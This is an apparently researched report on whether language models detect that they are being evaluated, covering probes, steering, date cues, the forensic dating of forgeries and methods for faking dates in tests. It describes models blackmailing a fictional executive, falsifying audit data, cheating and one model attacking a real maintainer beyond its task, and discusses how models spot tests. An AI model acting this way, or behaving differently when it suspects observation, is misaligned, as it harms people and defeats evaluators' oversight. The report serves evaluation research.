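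They used a probe to avoid the problem. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a question about whether it knew it was being evaluated, answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity both times. The average difference over many such pairs gave them a "test" direction in that activity. They could then measure how far the activity for any new prompt lay in that direction. The probe scored 0.82 at separating test prompts from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.58.

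The probe marked every prompt from one well-known test about insider trading as test-like, but only 37 per cent of the prompts from another deception test. It also reacted to maths questions from real users when they resembled benchmark questions. So a probe may partly detect the usual features of tests, and a model can represent those features without inferring anything from them.

Probe readings often don't match the suspicion a model expresses in writing. The Mila researchers compared the two prompt by prompt, and the correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer. For most of the models, random directions correlated with written suspicion about as strongly as the probes did. An investigator who finds no suspicion in a chain of thought therefore can't assume that a probe would find none, or vice versa.

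Steering adds the same direction to the model's internal activity while the model is writing, to see what changes. In four models, steering towards "test" raised the average suspicion score by 0.2 to 1.5 points out of 3. Steering the other way did little, because there was hardly any written suspicion to remove. Steering too strongly can also break the model, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty answers. Still, the results show that this direction can cause a model to write that it is being tested, which a correlation alone couldn't establish.

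All these methods need a comparison with real use, where any suspicion of a test is mistaken. The UK institute's researchers cite OpenAI's finding that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. That rate is low, but a million tasks would still include 7,600 such cases.

### Experiments that change only the date

A researcher could use any of these methods to test the effect of dates by running the same prompts with dates before and after the cutoff, then comparing the suspicion models express in writing or the probe scores. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the claim that an odd date makes models suspect a test rests on individual transcripts and the reasons models give.

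The reasons models give suggest that the date usually plays a small part. When the UK institute's researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer it was attacking was a real person, 12 per cent of its answers cited the year 2026 as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. 90 per cent cited CLAUDE.md, a file in the maintainer's project that holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. 83 per cent cited the mention of AI tools in the maintainer's profile. Even if the date had been corrected, the model would still have had many other weak arguments. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that influenced it, and a date could make it more willing to accept the other arguments.

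*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested cues other than dates by putting a short note before otherwise identical prompts, in six languages and with four models. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation shifted the models' behaviour on harmful requests by 13.8 points, compared with a note describing ordinary use. A note that responses were logged to improve the service shifted it by only 2.5 points. The same experiment could easily be run with a date instead of a note. A date might affect larger models more, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models rely more on context and less on the format of a prompt as they grow.

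Two recent studies change only the date, but they measure changes in the models' answers, not whether the models suspect a test. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models the same benchmark questions with different dates in the system prompt. Switching from one plausible date to another, both between 2024 and 2026, changed whether the answer was correct for a median of 6.6 per cent of questions. Moving the date by just one day did so for 4.3 per cent. Overall scores moved by only about two points because most gains and losses cancelled out.

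In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 14 per cent on school mathematics. They found no pattern in which dates helped. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51 per cent of the time, about as often as chance would produce. In one model, scores varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt as they did across dates, so the models seem to be sensitive to any small change in the prompt.

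The date also affects safety results in this way. Zahran and colleagues collected prompts that had got Llama-3.2-3B to answer harmful requests, and switching to another plausible date made 15 to 32 per cent of those prompts fail. A tester who saw that happen after changing 2025 to 2026 might conclude that the model suspected a test and had become more careful. To rule out noise, the tester would have to try many dates in each year.

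Very strange dates had a clearer effect on two models. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that changed each model's output most. One such date, in the year 3846, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of general knowledge by 36.5 points. A date in 1963 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of following instructions by nearly 19 points. Most of the losses came from refusals to answer, which are closer to the behaviour that evaluators worry about.

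But a refusal doesn't show that a model suspects a test. The prompt format for Llama-3.2-3B states the training cutoff just above the date, so the model may have treated the question as being about a period its training data didn't cover. The four other models showed no significant loss. The models also lost little when the date was 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, which computers sometimes report when a clock fails.

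### Gemini and the clever puzzle

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini often behaved worse once it suspected a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave too well. The researchers ran Gemini in three published test environments and used another language model to judge its actions and its full reasoning.

One of the environments was a set of 40 office tasks that conflict with ethics. In one task, a clinic has to pass an audit but its patient records are incomplete, so the model can either let the clinic fail or invent the missing data. In another environment, the model has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and can cheat by opening the file that contains it. In the last, a company's e-mails show that an executive is about to delete the model and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail.

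Gemini often wrote that a scenario was artificial. In the runs where it clearly did so, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. Among these runs, it behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation without consequences. In one run it decided that the solution to the puzzle was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle", the executive in the story.

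Some runs fit neither pattern. In one, Gemini identified the scenario as "a classic AI ethics test" and raised the possibility of a trap, but still falsified the data and expressed delight at how clever the puzzle was.

The researchers say their results are not direct evidence of a causal effect, because a scenario that reminds Gemini of a puzzle might also lead it to misbehave for other reasons. They doubt that Gemini calls the scenario a puzzle only as an excuse, since a model that writes "this is a puzzle" and then commits blackmail still fails the test. That argument is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which was trying to finish a task and stood to benefit from believing that its target was simulated.

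Gemini was right that these scenarios were fictional, and a person who blackmails a character in a game has done nothing wrong. The researchers accept this, but they point out that a model that so easily treats a situation as a puzzle might do the same in real use, when a real situation resembles one.

### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

The evidence for Claude suggests the opposite. Anthropic's system card for a Claude Opus model, cited by the researchers at Google DeepMind, reports less misaligned behaviour when the model wrote that it might be in a test. When Anthropic used steering to make the model write this less often, the misbehaviour increased. This is better evidence than a correlation, although steering can have side effects unrelated to tests.

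In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models harmful requests and began each model's reasoning with a statement that it was being evaluated. The share of safe responses rose by 33 per cent on average. QwQ-32B's share rose from 9 to 98 per cent.

These results are consistent with the ones for Gemini, because a harmful request makes the type of evaluation obvious, and a model that recognises a safety test can identify a good answer. Even here, recognition didn't always lead to better behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 still gave an unsafe response in 94.4 per cent of the cases in which its reasoning had leaned towards refusing.

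Other studies suggest that suspicion often changes behaviour very little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports Knecht and colleagues' (2026) finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they write that they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Fan and colleagues inserted the thought of being tested into the models' reasoning, which may have a stronger effect than a passing suspicion that a model forms on its own.

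### Telling a model that its target is real

In August 2026, AISI could not say to what extent Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario during the July incident. AISI researchers then replayed the incident to find out.

A long task produces more text than a model can hold in its context, so the model regularly writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the "live public internet, not a sandbox", that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program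 made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

The clarifications made Mythos 5 more likely to say that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With about four in place, it told the researchers this more often than not. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, just as it had without any.

Ordering the model not to attack worked much better than giving it facts. The attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done.

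The replays may have made the facts easier to ignore, because the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, although with a note that it wouldn't lead to the flag. The same document described a real person and included a plan to attack that person, and the model followed the plan. That is still a serious failure, but it may be better evidence of how strongly a model sticks to its own plans than of what it believed.

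Of the seven models that the researchers compared, six, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent for the rest.

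The longer Mythos 5 continued, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, though it hadn't found new evidence for this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and for a link in one. In these replays, at least, the attack came before the growing confidence, so the confidence can't have started it.

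None of the 16 clarifications told Mythos 5 that the current year was 2026, so the replays don't test whether correcting the date would have stopped the attack. That seems unlikely, since a plain statement about the live internet did not stop it.

### More suspicion, fewer attacks

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model stuck on a security exercise could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none.

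The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked less and suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers can't tell whether these models became better behaved or better at spotting this kind of test.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra was right when it wrote, in 89 per cent of runs, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It still attacked in almost a third of runs, though it might have been more careful on the real internet. The researchers count these attacks as a failure because they were outside the task it had been given. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote that real people were part of one.

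Suspicion also varied within a run. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated, and they often called the services simulated at one point and real at another. All except GPT-6 Astra called them real more often than simulated. A monitor that counted every mention of a simulation would overstate how suspicious these models were.

### What a strange date suggests to a model

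If a date does make a model suspicious, its behaviour will probably depend on how it interprets the date. Gemini has mostly interpreted late dates as a sign of fiction, and it behaved worse when it took a scenario for fiction. An odd date might therefore lead a tester to overestimate how badly Gemini behaves in real use. In Karpathy's conversation, however, Gemini 3 accused him of trying to trick it, which is closer to the traps that made Gemini more careful.

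A date could also have a real effect that is hard to detect. As an invented example, suppose that a strange date raises the share of runs in which a model suspects a simulation from 20 to 40 per cent. Suppose also that the model does something harmful in 18 per cent of runs when it has this suspicion and in 8 per cent when it doesn't. The overall rate of harmful behaviour then rises only from 10 to 12 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 3,800 runs with the strange date and as many with a normal one.

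## How experts date documents and expose forgeries

Historians, archivists and forensic examiners often have to decide whether a document is as old as it is said to be. They can rarely measure its age directly, so they look for features whose dates are known, such as a word, a fibre or a typeface.

Werthmann's *Zur Altersbestimmung von Papieren* describes an example from West Germany's federal agency for testing materials. A buyer had doubts about an expensive violin, supposedly by Antonio Stradivari, and brought the agency the paper label from inside it. A microscope showed that the label contained ground wood, which papermakers have had only since the 1840s, more than a century after Stradivari died in 1737.

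The label therefore dates from the 1840s at the earliest. Historians call this earliest possible date the *terminus post quem*, and the newest thing in a document sets it, however old the rest is. The latest possible date, or *terminus ante quem*, usually comes from outside the document, from the first reliable record that it existed.

An anachronism is a word, material or fact that did not exist at the date a document claims. One real anachronism shows that the date is wrong, but even many details that fit the date cannot prove it, because a careful forger gets most of the details right too. For example, rag paper is consistent with Stradivari's workshop, but a forger could have cut a blank strip of it from an old book.

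An anachronism also dates only the part that contains it. Werthmann concluded that the violin was probably a fake as well, but the fibres don't show that, because a dishonest dealer could have put a new label in an old violin.

The agency found materials from a wider range of dates in the orchestral parts of a supposedly lost Schubert symphony. It had to find out whether somebody could have copied out the parts at the end of the nineteenth century. The fibres and glue in the paper didn't rule that out. But all twelve sets of parts glowed under ultraviolet light because they contained optical brighteners, chemicals that make paper look whiter and that paper mills adopted widely in the 1950s. The copyist had also touched up photocopied pages with an ink that matched one sold since about 1964, and covered blots with a correction fluid sold since about 1970. Werthmann dated the parts to the 1960s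 at the earliest. Their finder then gave a new account of where the symphony had come from.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

Medieval popes supported their claims to political power with the Donation of Constantine. In this decree, supposedly from the early fourth century, the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote a treatise arguing that the decree was a forgery.

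Much of Valla's case against the decree concerned its language. The decree lists "satraps" among Constantine's high officials, but satraps were Persian governors, and Valla knew of no Roman text that placed them at the emperor's side. It describes a diadem as a crown of gold and jewels, but Valla argued that in Constantine's time the word meant a band of cloth. It also names Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch, although Constantine had not yet founded the city at the decree's supposed date. In another passage, he is still planning to build it.

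Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The point about satraps depends on which Latin texts survived and which of them Valla knew, so a newly found letter could have weakened it. Valla was also working from copies, and a later scribe may have replaced an old word with a more familiar one, so a late word in a copy doesn't prove that the original was late. But scribes' changes are a poor explanation for the decree as a whole, because its errors of language, geography and history are spread throughout the text.

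Valla also looked for evidence outside the decree. If an emperor had given away half his empire, historians of the time should have mentioned it, and Sylvester should have appointed governors or issued coins. Valla found none of this evidence.

Valla had a motive to find a forgery, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope. But his readers could check for themselves when Constantine founded Constantinople, so they did not have to trust him. Most historians now date the decree to the eighth century.

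### The Hitler diaries

On 22 April 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* announced that one of its reporters had found Hitler's diaries, in sixty handwritten volumes. Two weeks later, West Germany's Federal Archives declared them forgeries.

Werthmann's agency examined the volumes for 1934, 1941 and 1943 but could take only tiny samples. Much of the material fitted the period. The fibres in the paper and the red seal cord gave no useful date, and the minerals in the paper were normal for the time. Other materials were newer:

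| Material | Volumes | First trials or patent | Wider production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightener in the writing paper | 1934 (faint glow), 1941, 1943 | About 1941 | After 1945 |
| Partly chemical wood pulp in the covers | 1934, 1941 | 1920s and 1930s | Mid to late 1950s |
| Perlon, a kind of nylon, in the sewing thread | 1934, 1941, 1943 | June 1938 | Small-scale from 1940 |
| Polyester in the binding gauze | 1941 | 1941, in England | 1953 |

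The Perlon thread in the 1934 volume is an anachronism, because the patent came four years later. In the 1943 volume the same thread is only improbable, since German factories had been making small amounts of it for three years. Nothing Werthmann reports from the 1943 volume was strictly impossible then. Someone determined to defend it could suppose that Hitler's bookbinder had obtained experimental paper and a scarce new thread, but they would have to explain why this volume was genuine when the 1934 volume from the same source was plainly false.

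Henke's *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* describes how he and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage checked the diaries' contents at the Federal Archives. An entry for 22 June 1934 calls Franz Gürtner "Reich and Prussian Minister of Justice", a title that nobody used officially before 16 October. Another mentions a law that the government never issued. The writer never corrected his text in more than twelve years of entries, and knew no more about politics than an ordinary newspaper reader.

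Henke and Oldenhage then found out why. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had taken much of his material from the Nazi party's newspaper and from a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, repeating many of their mistakes and adding his own. For example, in August 1937 Hitler sent a telegram congratulating General Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. The diary has Epp congratulating Hitler on that anniversary instead, although Hitler was only 48.

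A copied mistake is excellent evidence for dating, because two writers are unlikely to make the same one independently. Domarus's edition appeared in 1962 and 1963, so the passages that depend on it cannot be older than that. The paper, glue and thread would each have allowed an earlier date than the contents do. Henke thought that any historian who knew recent German history could have exposed the diaries.

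### The ink of the Vinland Map

The Vinland Map took far longer to settle. This parchment world map, which shows part of North America as an island called Vinland, came on the market in 1957. Yale University announced it in 1965 in a book that dated it to about 1440, half a century before Columbus crossed the Atlantic.

Most of the argument about the map was over its ink, but its text also raised doubts of the kind Valla had raised. Saenger (1998), in *Vinland Re-read*, objects to the name "Erissonius" for Leif Eriksson, because medieval Latin would normally have "Erici filius", son of Erik. He also cites the researcher Kirsten Seaver, who found that two of the captions repeat a mistake from a 1767 history of Greenland about a voyage Leif supposedly made with a companion.

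The ink lines have two layers, a yellowish stain and flaking black ink on top. In 1974 the microscopist Walter McCrone reported that the yellow layer contained anatase, a form of titanium dioxide. The grains were smooth, rounded and nearly all the same size, like those of a manufactured pigment, whereas ground natural anatase is jagged and uneven. Manufacturers could not make such a pigment until about 1920.

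This conclusion depended on a claim about what had not existed in the fifteenth century, and critics disputed that claim. According to Ohio State University's *The Vinland Map*, the mineralogist Charles Weaver reported in 1976 that anatase in ordinary clay can have essentially the same size and shape as the map's, so the map's anatase could have come from dust. The chemist Jacqueline Olin proposed that medieval ink makers had produced anatase by accident from an iron ore that contains titanium. In 1987 a group led by Thomas Cahill found only traces of titanium in the ink, and some elsewhere on the map. The McCrone Institute objects that Cahill measured a large fraction of a cubic millimetre at a time, so his readings would combine the thin layer of ink with the parchment under it.

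Brown and Clark (2002), in *Analysis of Pigmentary Materials on the Vinland Map and Tartar Relation*, tested these explanations by shining a laser on small spots and measuring the scattered light, which identifies the compound. They found anatase in the yellow lines but none on the bare parchment, where dust would also have settled. They also found none of the ore that Olin's explanation requires. Her process would have produced almost shapeless anatase, and a medieval ink maker would have had to heat it to at least 800 degrees to get crystals like the map's.

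Their best evidence, which has little to do with titanium, is the yellow border along the map's black lines. Common medieval inks made with iron salts slowly eat into parchment and leave a border like this, but the map's black ink is carbon, which doesn't. Somebody must therefore have drawn the yellow lines first and the black ones over them, and the obvious reason to do that is to imitate the effects of age.

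In 2021 Yale scanned the whole map with X-rays that reveal which elements are present, so its defenders could no longer argue that testing a different spot might have given a different result. The scan found titanium everywhere there was ink, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map*. The curator Raymond Clemens said there was "no reasonable doubt" left, according to NHPR's *The Vinland Map, Thought To Be The Oldest Map Of America* (2021).

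The pigment and the first sale place the map between the early 1920s and 1957. Sources disagree about the start of that period because the pigment's patent dates from 1917, its cream form from about 1920 and its white form from about 1923. A disagreement of a few years doesn't matter when the map's claimed date is 1440.

### Carbon from nuclear tests

The parchment of the Vinland Map is much older than its ink. Scientific American reported a radiocarbon date of 1434 for the parchment, which fit the map's supposed date of about 1440. Forgers like old materials because their age supports the false date. Han van Meegeren, who sold fake Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, scraped down old pictures and painted on their canvases.

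Radiocarbon dating uses carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that plants take in from the air. It decays at a known rate after the plant dies, so the amount left in linen, cotton or oil shows roughly when the plant grew. Werthmann puts the margin of error at more than 50 years, which rules out the ordinary method for modern paper.

Nuclear weapons tests made recent plant material much easier to date. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and it has been falling since. A plant that grew then or in the decades after contains more carbon-14 than any plant from 1900. The excess can also show roughly when the plant grew, although the same level may match two dates, one while carbon-14 was rising and one while it was falling.

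In 2019 French police asked for tests on paintings that seemed to date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, researchers took canvas fibres from two of them, one Impressionist and one Pointillist, and reduced each sample to about a milligram of carbon. Both samples had too much carbon-14 for that period, so the canvases were modern and the supposed artists could not have painted on them.

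Dating the canvas doesn't expose a forger who painted on an old one. *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (Hendriks et al., 2019) describes a test of the paint instead, using a picture by a known forger, Robert Trotter. He had painted it in the style of American folk art, signed it "Sarah Honn" and dated it 5 May 1866, according to Lab Manager's *Exposing Modern Forgers*. According to Lopatka's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art*, the canvas could have come from any time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, so it was consistent with that date. But a chip of paint weighing less than a fifth of a milligram contained oil from after 1950.

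Hendriks and her colleagues point out that looking for anachronistic materials can fail, because a forger can avoid pigments that didn't exist at the claimed date. The oil that binds the pigment is harder to get right. A forger can buy an old canvas, but the oil has to be liquid when he paints, so it is usually fresh.

The method has several sources of error. A restorer may have retouched a genuine old painting with modern oil, and a sample from that spot would make the painting look like a forgery. Varnish made from petroleum makes a sample look older than it is, because the carbon in petroleum is so old that almost no carbon-14 is left. Canvas may also lie in a shop before anyone paints on it, and *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating* mentions gaps of several years. A forgery made before the nuclear tests, such as one of van Meegeren's, contains no excess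 carbon-14.

### Calibri and the meaning of "first available"

In 2017 Pakistani investigators were looking into the wealth of the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. His daughter, Maryam Nawaz, presented a trust deed dated February 2006 to show that her brother owned certain offshore companies and that she was only a trustee. Robert Radley, a document examiner in London, recognised the typeface as Calibri, which Microsoft introduced with Office 2007 and Windows Vista. Dawn's *JIT report raises doubts about use of 'Calibri' font in papers* quotes his opinion that the deed's date must be false because Calibri was not commercially available before 31 January 2007.

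The conclusion doesn't follow, because people could obtain Calibri before they could buy it. Its history has several possible starting points:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Lucas de Groot starts designing Calibri |
| March 2004 or later | He sends the final files to Microsoft |
| 2004 | Early previews of the next Windows include it |
| April 2005 | A test version of Windows Vista includes it |
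| February 2006 | The date on the deed |
| June 2006 | Microsoft releases a test version to the public |
| 30 November 2006 | Large customers can get Office 2007 |
| 30 January 2007 | Office 2007 and Vista go on general sale |

In *Will Calibri leave Pakistan sans Sharif?*, the font expert Phinney (2017) describes the 2004 previews. Most of the other dates come from de Groot's company, which answered questions from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Under cross-examination, Radley conceded that the April 2005 version existed. According to Shehzad (2018), in *Avenfield reference*, he also accepted that tens of thousands of people had been testing it, though he described them as IT experts, software engineers and manufacturers.

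A deed in Calibri is very unlikely to date from February 2006, because its author would have had to use an unfamiliar typeface from unfinished software for a legal document. A date of 2003 would be impossible. Phinney called the 2006 date "highly suspicious" but thought it debatable whether the font was conclusive evidence. De Groot believed somebody had produced the deed much later.

A court convicted Maryam Nawaz in July 2018, and the Islamabad High Court acquitted her in 2022. Business Recorder's *Detailed verdict on appeals against conviction* reports that the judges rejected the font evidence because they did not consider Radley an expert and because he had admitted that Calibri was available in 2006, though only to a few people. Phinney had thought it reasonable to make the defence explain such an improbable document, but the High Court held that the burden of proof had stayed with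 the prosecution throughout.

The acquittal doesn't show that the deed is from 2006. The court also relied on other gaps in the case, including a lack of proof that Maryam Nawaz was her father's dependant. A document can also have a false date and still be signed by the people whose names are on it. Dawn reports that one of the judges drew this distinction during the appeal, remarking that the deed could be called back-dated but not forged, because neither she nor her brother had disowned it.

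Radley's argument would have been sounder if he had called the date improbable and explained how few people had the font. Werthmann was more careful with the Perlon thread, which he ruled out for 1934 but considered only unlikely for 1941 and 1943.

De Groot proposed settling the matter by looking for other Calibri documents from 2006 by the same person. Anyone so fond of the font, he wrote, should have used it for other documents too, and some of those "should be in the hands of other people as well".

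### Provenance

De Groot was asking for a kind of provenance, which is an independent record of where a document has been. A library catalogue, a dated receipt or a file number in a government register can provide it. Examiners trust such records more than a document's appearance because a forger has complete control over the appearance but much less over what a librarian wrote down decades earlier.

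The papers that *Stern* first showed Henke in 1982 had no such record. They were loose sheets with no link to any government department or party office, and the journalists would not explain where they had come from. Henke could not place them among other files, so he suggested testing the handwriting and the paper instead.

A seller's account of where a document came from isn't independent evidence. Laurence Witten, the dealer who sold the Vinland Map, said in 1966 that he had visited the private library it came from, but Saenger notes that in 1989 he admitted he had never been there. He had bought the map from Enzo Ferrajoli, whom a Spanish court convicted of stealing books and manuscripts from the cathedral library in Zaragoza.

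The map had surfaced with two genuine medieval manuscripts, and in 1998 Saenger wrote that nothing linked any of the three to Zaragoza. Fine Books Magazine's *The Vinland Map Saga* describes how John Paul Floyd, a self-described amateur from Glasgow, found a link in 2011. He searched online for the friar who wrote one of the manuscripts, and within a few hours he found a Spanish exhibition catalogue from 1893 that listed both manuscripts as the cathedral's property but did not mention a map. The exhibition celebrated the anniversary of Columbus's voyage, so its organisers would hardly have overlooked an earlier picture of America.

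The catalogue also shows why a missing provenance doesn't prove forgery. Until 2011 the genuine manuscripts had no more known history than the fake map, probably because thieves and their customers had good reason to hide it.

Somebody had used the genuine manuscripts to make the map more convincing. A Latin note on the map's back appears to connect it to one of them, and Yale's scans showed that somebody had altered the note. Clemens considers the alteration "powerful evidence" of deliberate forgery, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Medieval Map of North America Identified as 20th Century Forgery*. Without it, the map might have been an innocent modern drawing that a dealer later passed off as old.

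### How examiners go wrong

A West German police laboratory, an American examiner and a Swiss examiner all wrongly concluded that Hitler had written the *Stern* papers. Dummies' *Forensics Case Faking Hitler's Diaries* explains that the American and the Swiss unknowingly used comparison samples that came from the same source as the diaries, so they were right that one person had written both. The police laboratory made its mistake even though Henke had sent it genuine Hitler handwriting from the archives. Henke admits that he was not surprised when the other two agreed with the laboratory, but their opinions depended on contaminated samples.

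On 28 March 1983 a federal police expert warned *Stern*'s reporter, in Henke's presence, that at least one sheet might contain brighteners from after Hitler's death. The expert wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding. *Stern* published less than four weeks later, without involving its own historians.

Yale also let only three scholars help authenticate the Vinland Map, because the donor who paid for the map insisted on secrecy until the book came out. One of them, Thomas Marston, described the script although he had no formal training in old handwriting and was a good friend of the dealer. Outside specialists sometimes disagreed too. Brown and Clark remark that studies of the script seemed to support or undermine any proposed date, "depending on who conducts them".

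An examiner who knows which answer a client wants may lean towards it without noticing. Radley told the court that he had not read the contents of the deeds, which would have protected him from some of that influence. But before his cross-examination, he spent more than two hours discussing his notes with a group that included prosecution officials.

Henke and Oldenhage examined the diaries separately so that neither could influence the other. One tested the historical background and the other the details of the entries. Both must have known that many journalists and historians already suspected a forgery, but their findings are still reliable because other people can check them against dated government records.

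Examiners can also be wrong about what existed when. Dummies lists viscose in the bindings among the materials that exposed the diaries, but Werthmann, who tested them, found that bindings from the period could have contained viscose, so viscose alone would not have shown that the diaries were forged. Anyone who rejected the Vinland Map in the belief that no European had reached America before Columbus would have made a worse mistake. Archaeologists have since uncovered a Norse settlement in Newfoundland, so the voyages the map refers to were real, even though the map is a forgery.

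## Faking dates in tests and measuring what date a model believes

When a tester sets a false date in a test, everything the model can see has to fit that date, because one real anachronism is enough to expose it. A forger faces much the same problem, but an examiner who doubts a forged document can check it against sources in a library. The tester has an advantage because a model usually sees the outside world only through tools that the tester controls.

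Economists have studied tests set in the past, but no published study appears to compare past and future dates in safety tests. Most claims about future dates are therefore inferences from document dating, certificate rules and experiments with software.

### Setting a test in the past

A tester who fakes a past date, such as March 2024, can use real news, prices and software from that time. But the tester has to remove everything that came later, both from the material the model reads and from the model's own memory.

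Removing all later information from test material is hard. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system tested on past questions with a search engine that returns only pages dated before a chosen cutoff. A page can keep its old date after an update, so a language model also checks the results for later information. Revised figures can still get through, because some sources correct their past values. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) includes a subtler case in its instructions for spotting leaks, where something happened secretly before the cutoff date and was revealed after it. For example, an article about a fraud in 2022 leaks later information if nobody knew of the fraud until 2024.

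The model's memory is a bigger problem. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about 2,226 dated American facts, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. In one version of each question, every possible answer appeared twice, once as an outcome the model already knew and once as a prediction. The researchers then told the models to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question. With this instruction, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 1 per cent of its answers, down from 39 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed.

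When measuring knowledge, the researchers excluded the 47 per cent of numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. On the rest, GPT-5 was right 76 per cent of the time and guessing would have been right about 27 per cent of the time, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

GPT-5 may just have been following the instruction, since anyone in May 2023 would have called an answer about June a prediction. But even when it wasn't told to assume a date, it correctly answered 61 per cent of the questions whose answers it said it didn't know, so testers can't rely on what a model says it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, since a model may avoid mentioning later events while its predictions still benefit from them. The paper therefore looks for leaks in the models' forecasting scores rather than in their reasoning.

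In a forecasting test, such memories make the score too high. In a safety test, they can also show the model that the date is false. For example, a model that remembers the result of the November 2024 American election can rule out March 2024 as the current date.

Choosing a date just after the model's stated cutoff doesn't reliably solve this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months further. Only the release date is a strict limit, and the system prompt can still add later facts. A stated cutoff can also overstate how recent a model's knowledge is. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on their questions fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021.

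### Setting a test in the future

A future date avoids the memory problem, because no current model has training data from December 2027. The tester has to invent that month's events, which will differ from what really happens. This does no harm as long as the model has no more information about the month than the tester does. The model can still check the invented events against anything scheduled in advance. For example, France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, so a fake French newspaper from that December has to name the winner.

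The invented history goes out of date in stages. A model with training data up to June 2027, six months before the test's date, would know who won the French election. The more history a tester invents, the sooner a new model can find a mistake in it. A test that contains only a date would last longer, but it would look odd if nobody in a business mentioned the outside world for a year.

Testers can at least choose a date that the model might see in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a training cutoff of May 2026, a release on 24 July 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 24 July 2027. Any date between the release and 24 July 2027 is therefore ordinary for that model. A date in June 2026, before the release, would be better evidence that the model is being tested.

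Tests can also reuse real records. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays a real user's session with an agent and adds a test question at the end. Another method removes identifying details from the beginnings of real conversations and has a new model continue them. Models suspect a test about as often in these conversations as in real use. The dates in a real record are consistent because they were once true. But once a new model's training data extend past those dates, a test that reuses the record is set in the past.

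### A simulated office in December 2027

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a tester copies a small company's computers, with its permission, and sets the clocks on the copies forward a year. Claude Opus 5 is asked to keep the accounts. The example is invented, and the order in which its date cues fail is inferred, since nobody appears to have tried this on a model.

A script can add a year to all the file times in seconds. But adding 365 days moves every file one day later in the week, so a company open from Monday to Friday seems to have worked from Tuesday to Saturday. Adding 364 days, exactly 52 weeks, keeps the days of the week the same and moves Christmas by only one day. The tester also has to edit dates in the text of the files, because an e-mail about a meeting on "Friday 4 December" would be wrong in 2027, when the 4th is a Saturday.

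Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, survey how security software uses timestamps. They point out that a computer stores several timestamps for each file, and that an independent log can reveal when somebody has altered them. The tester can leave that log out of this office. Heinzl and Nissl also warn that forged timestamps can be entirely consistent with each other, so a careful tester's timestamps would probably pass as real.

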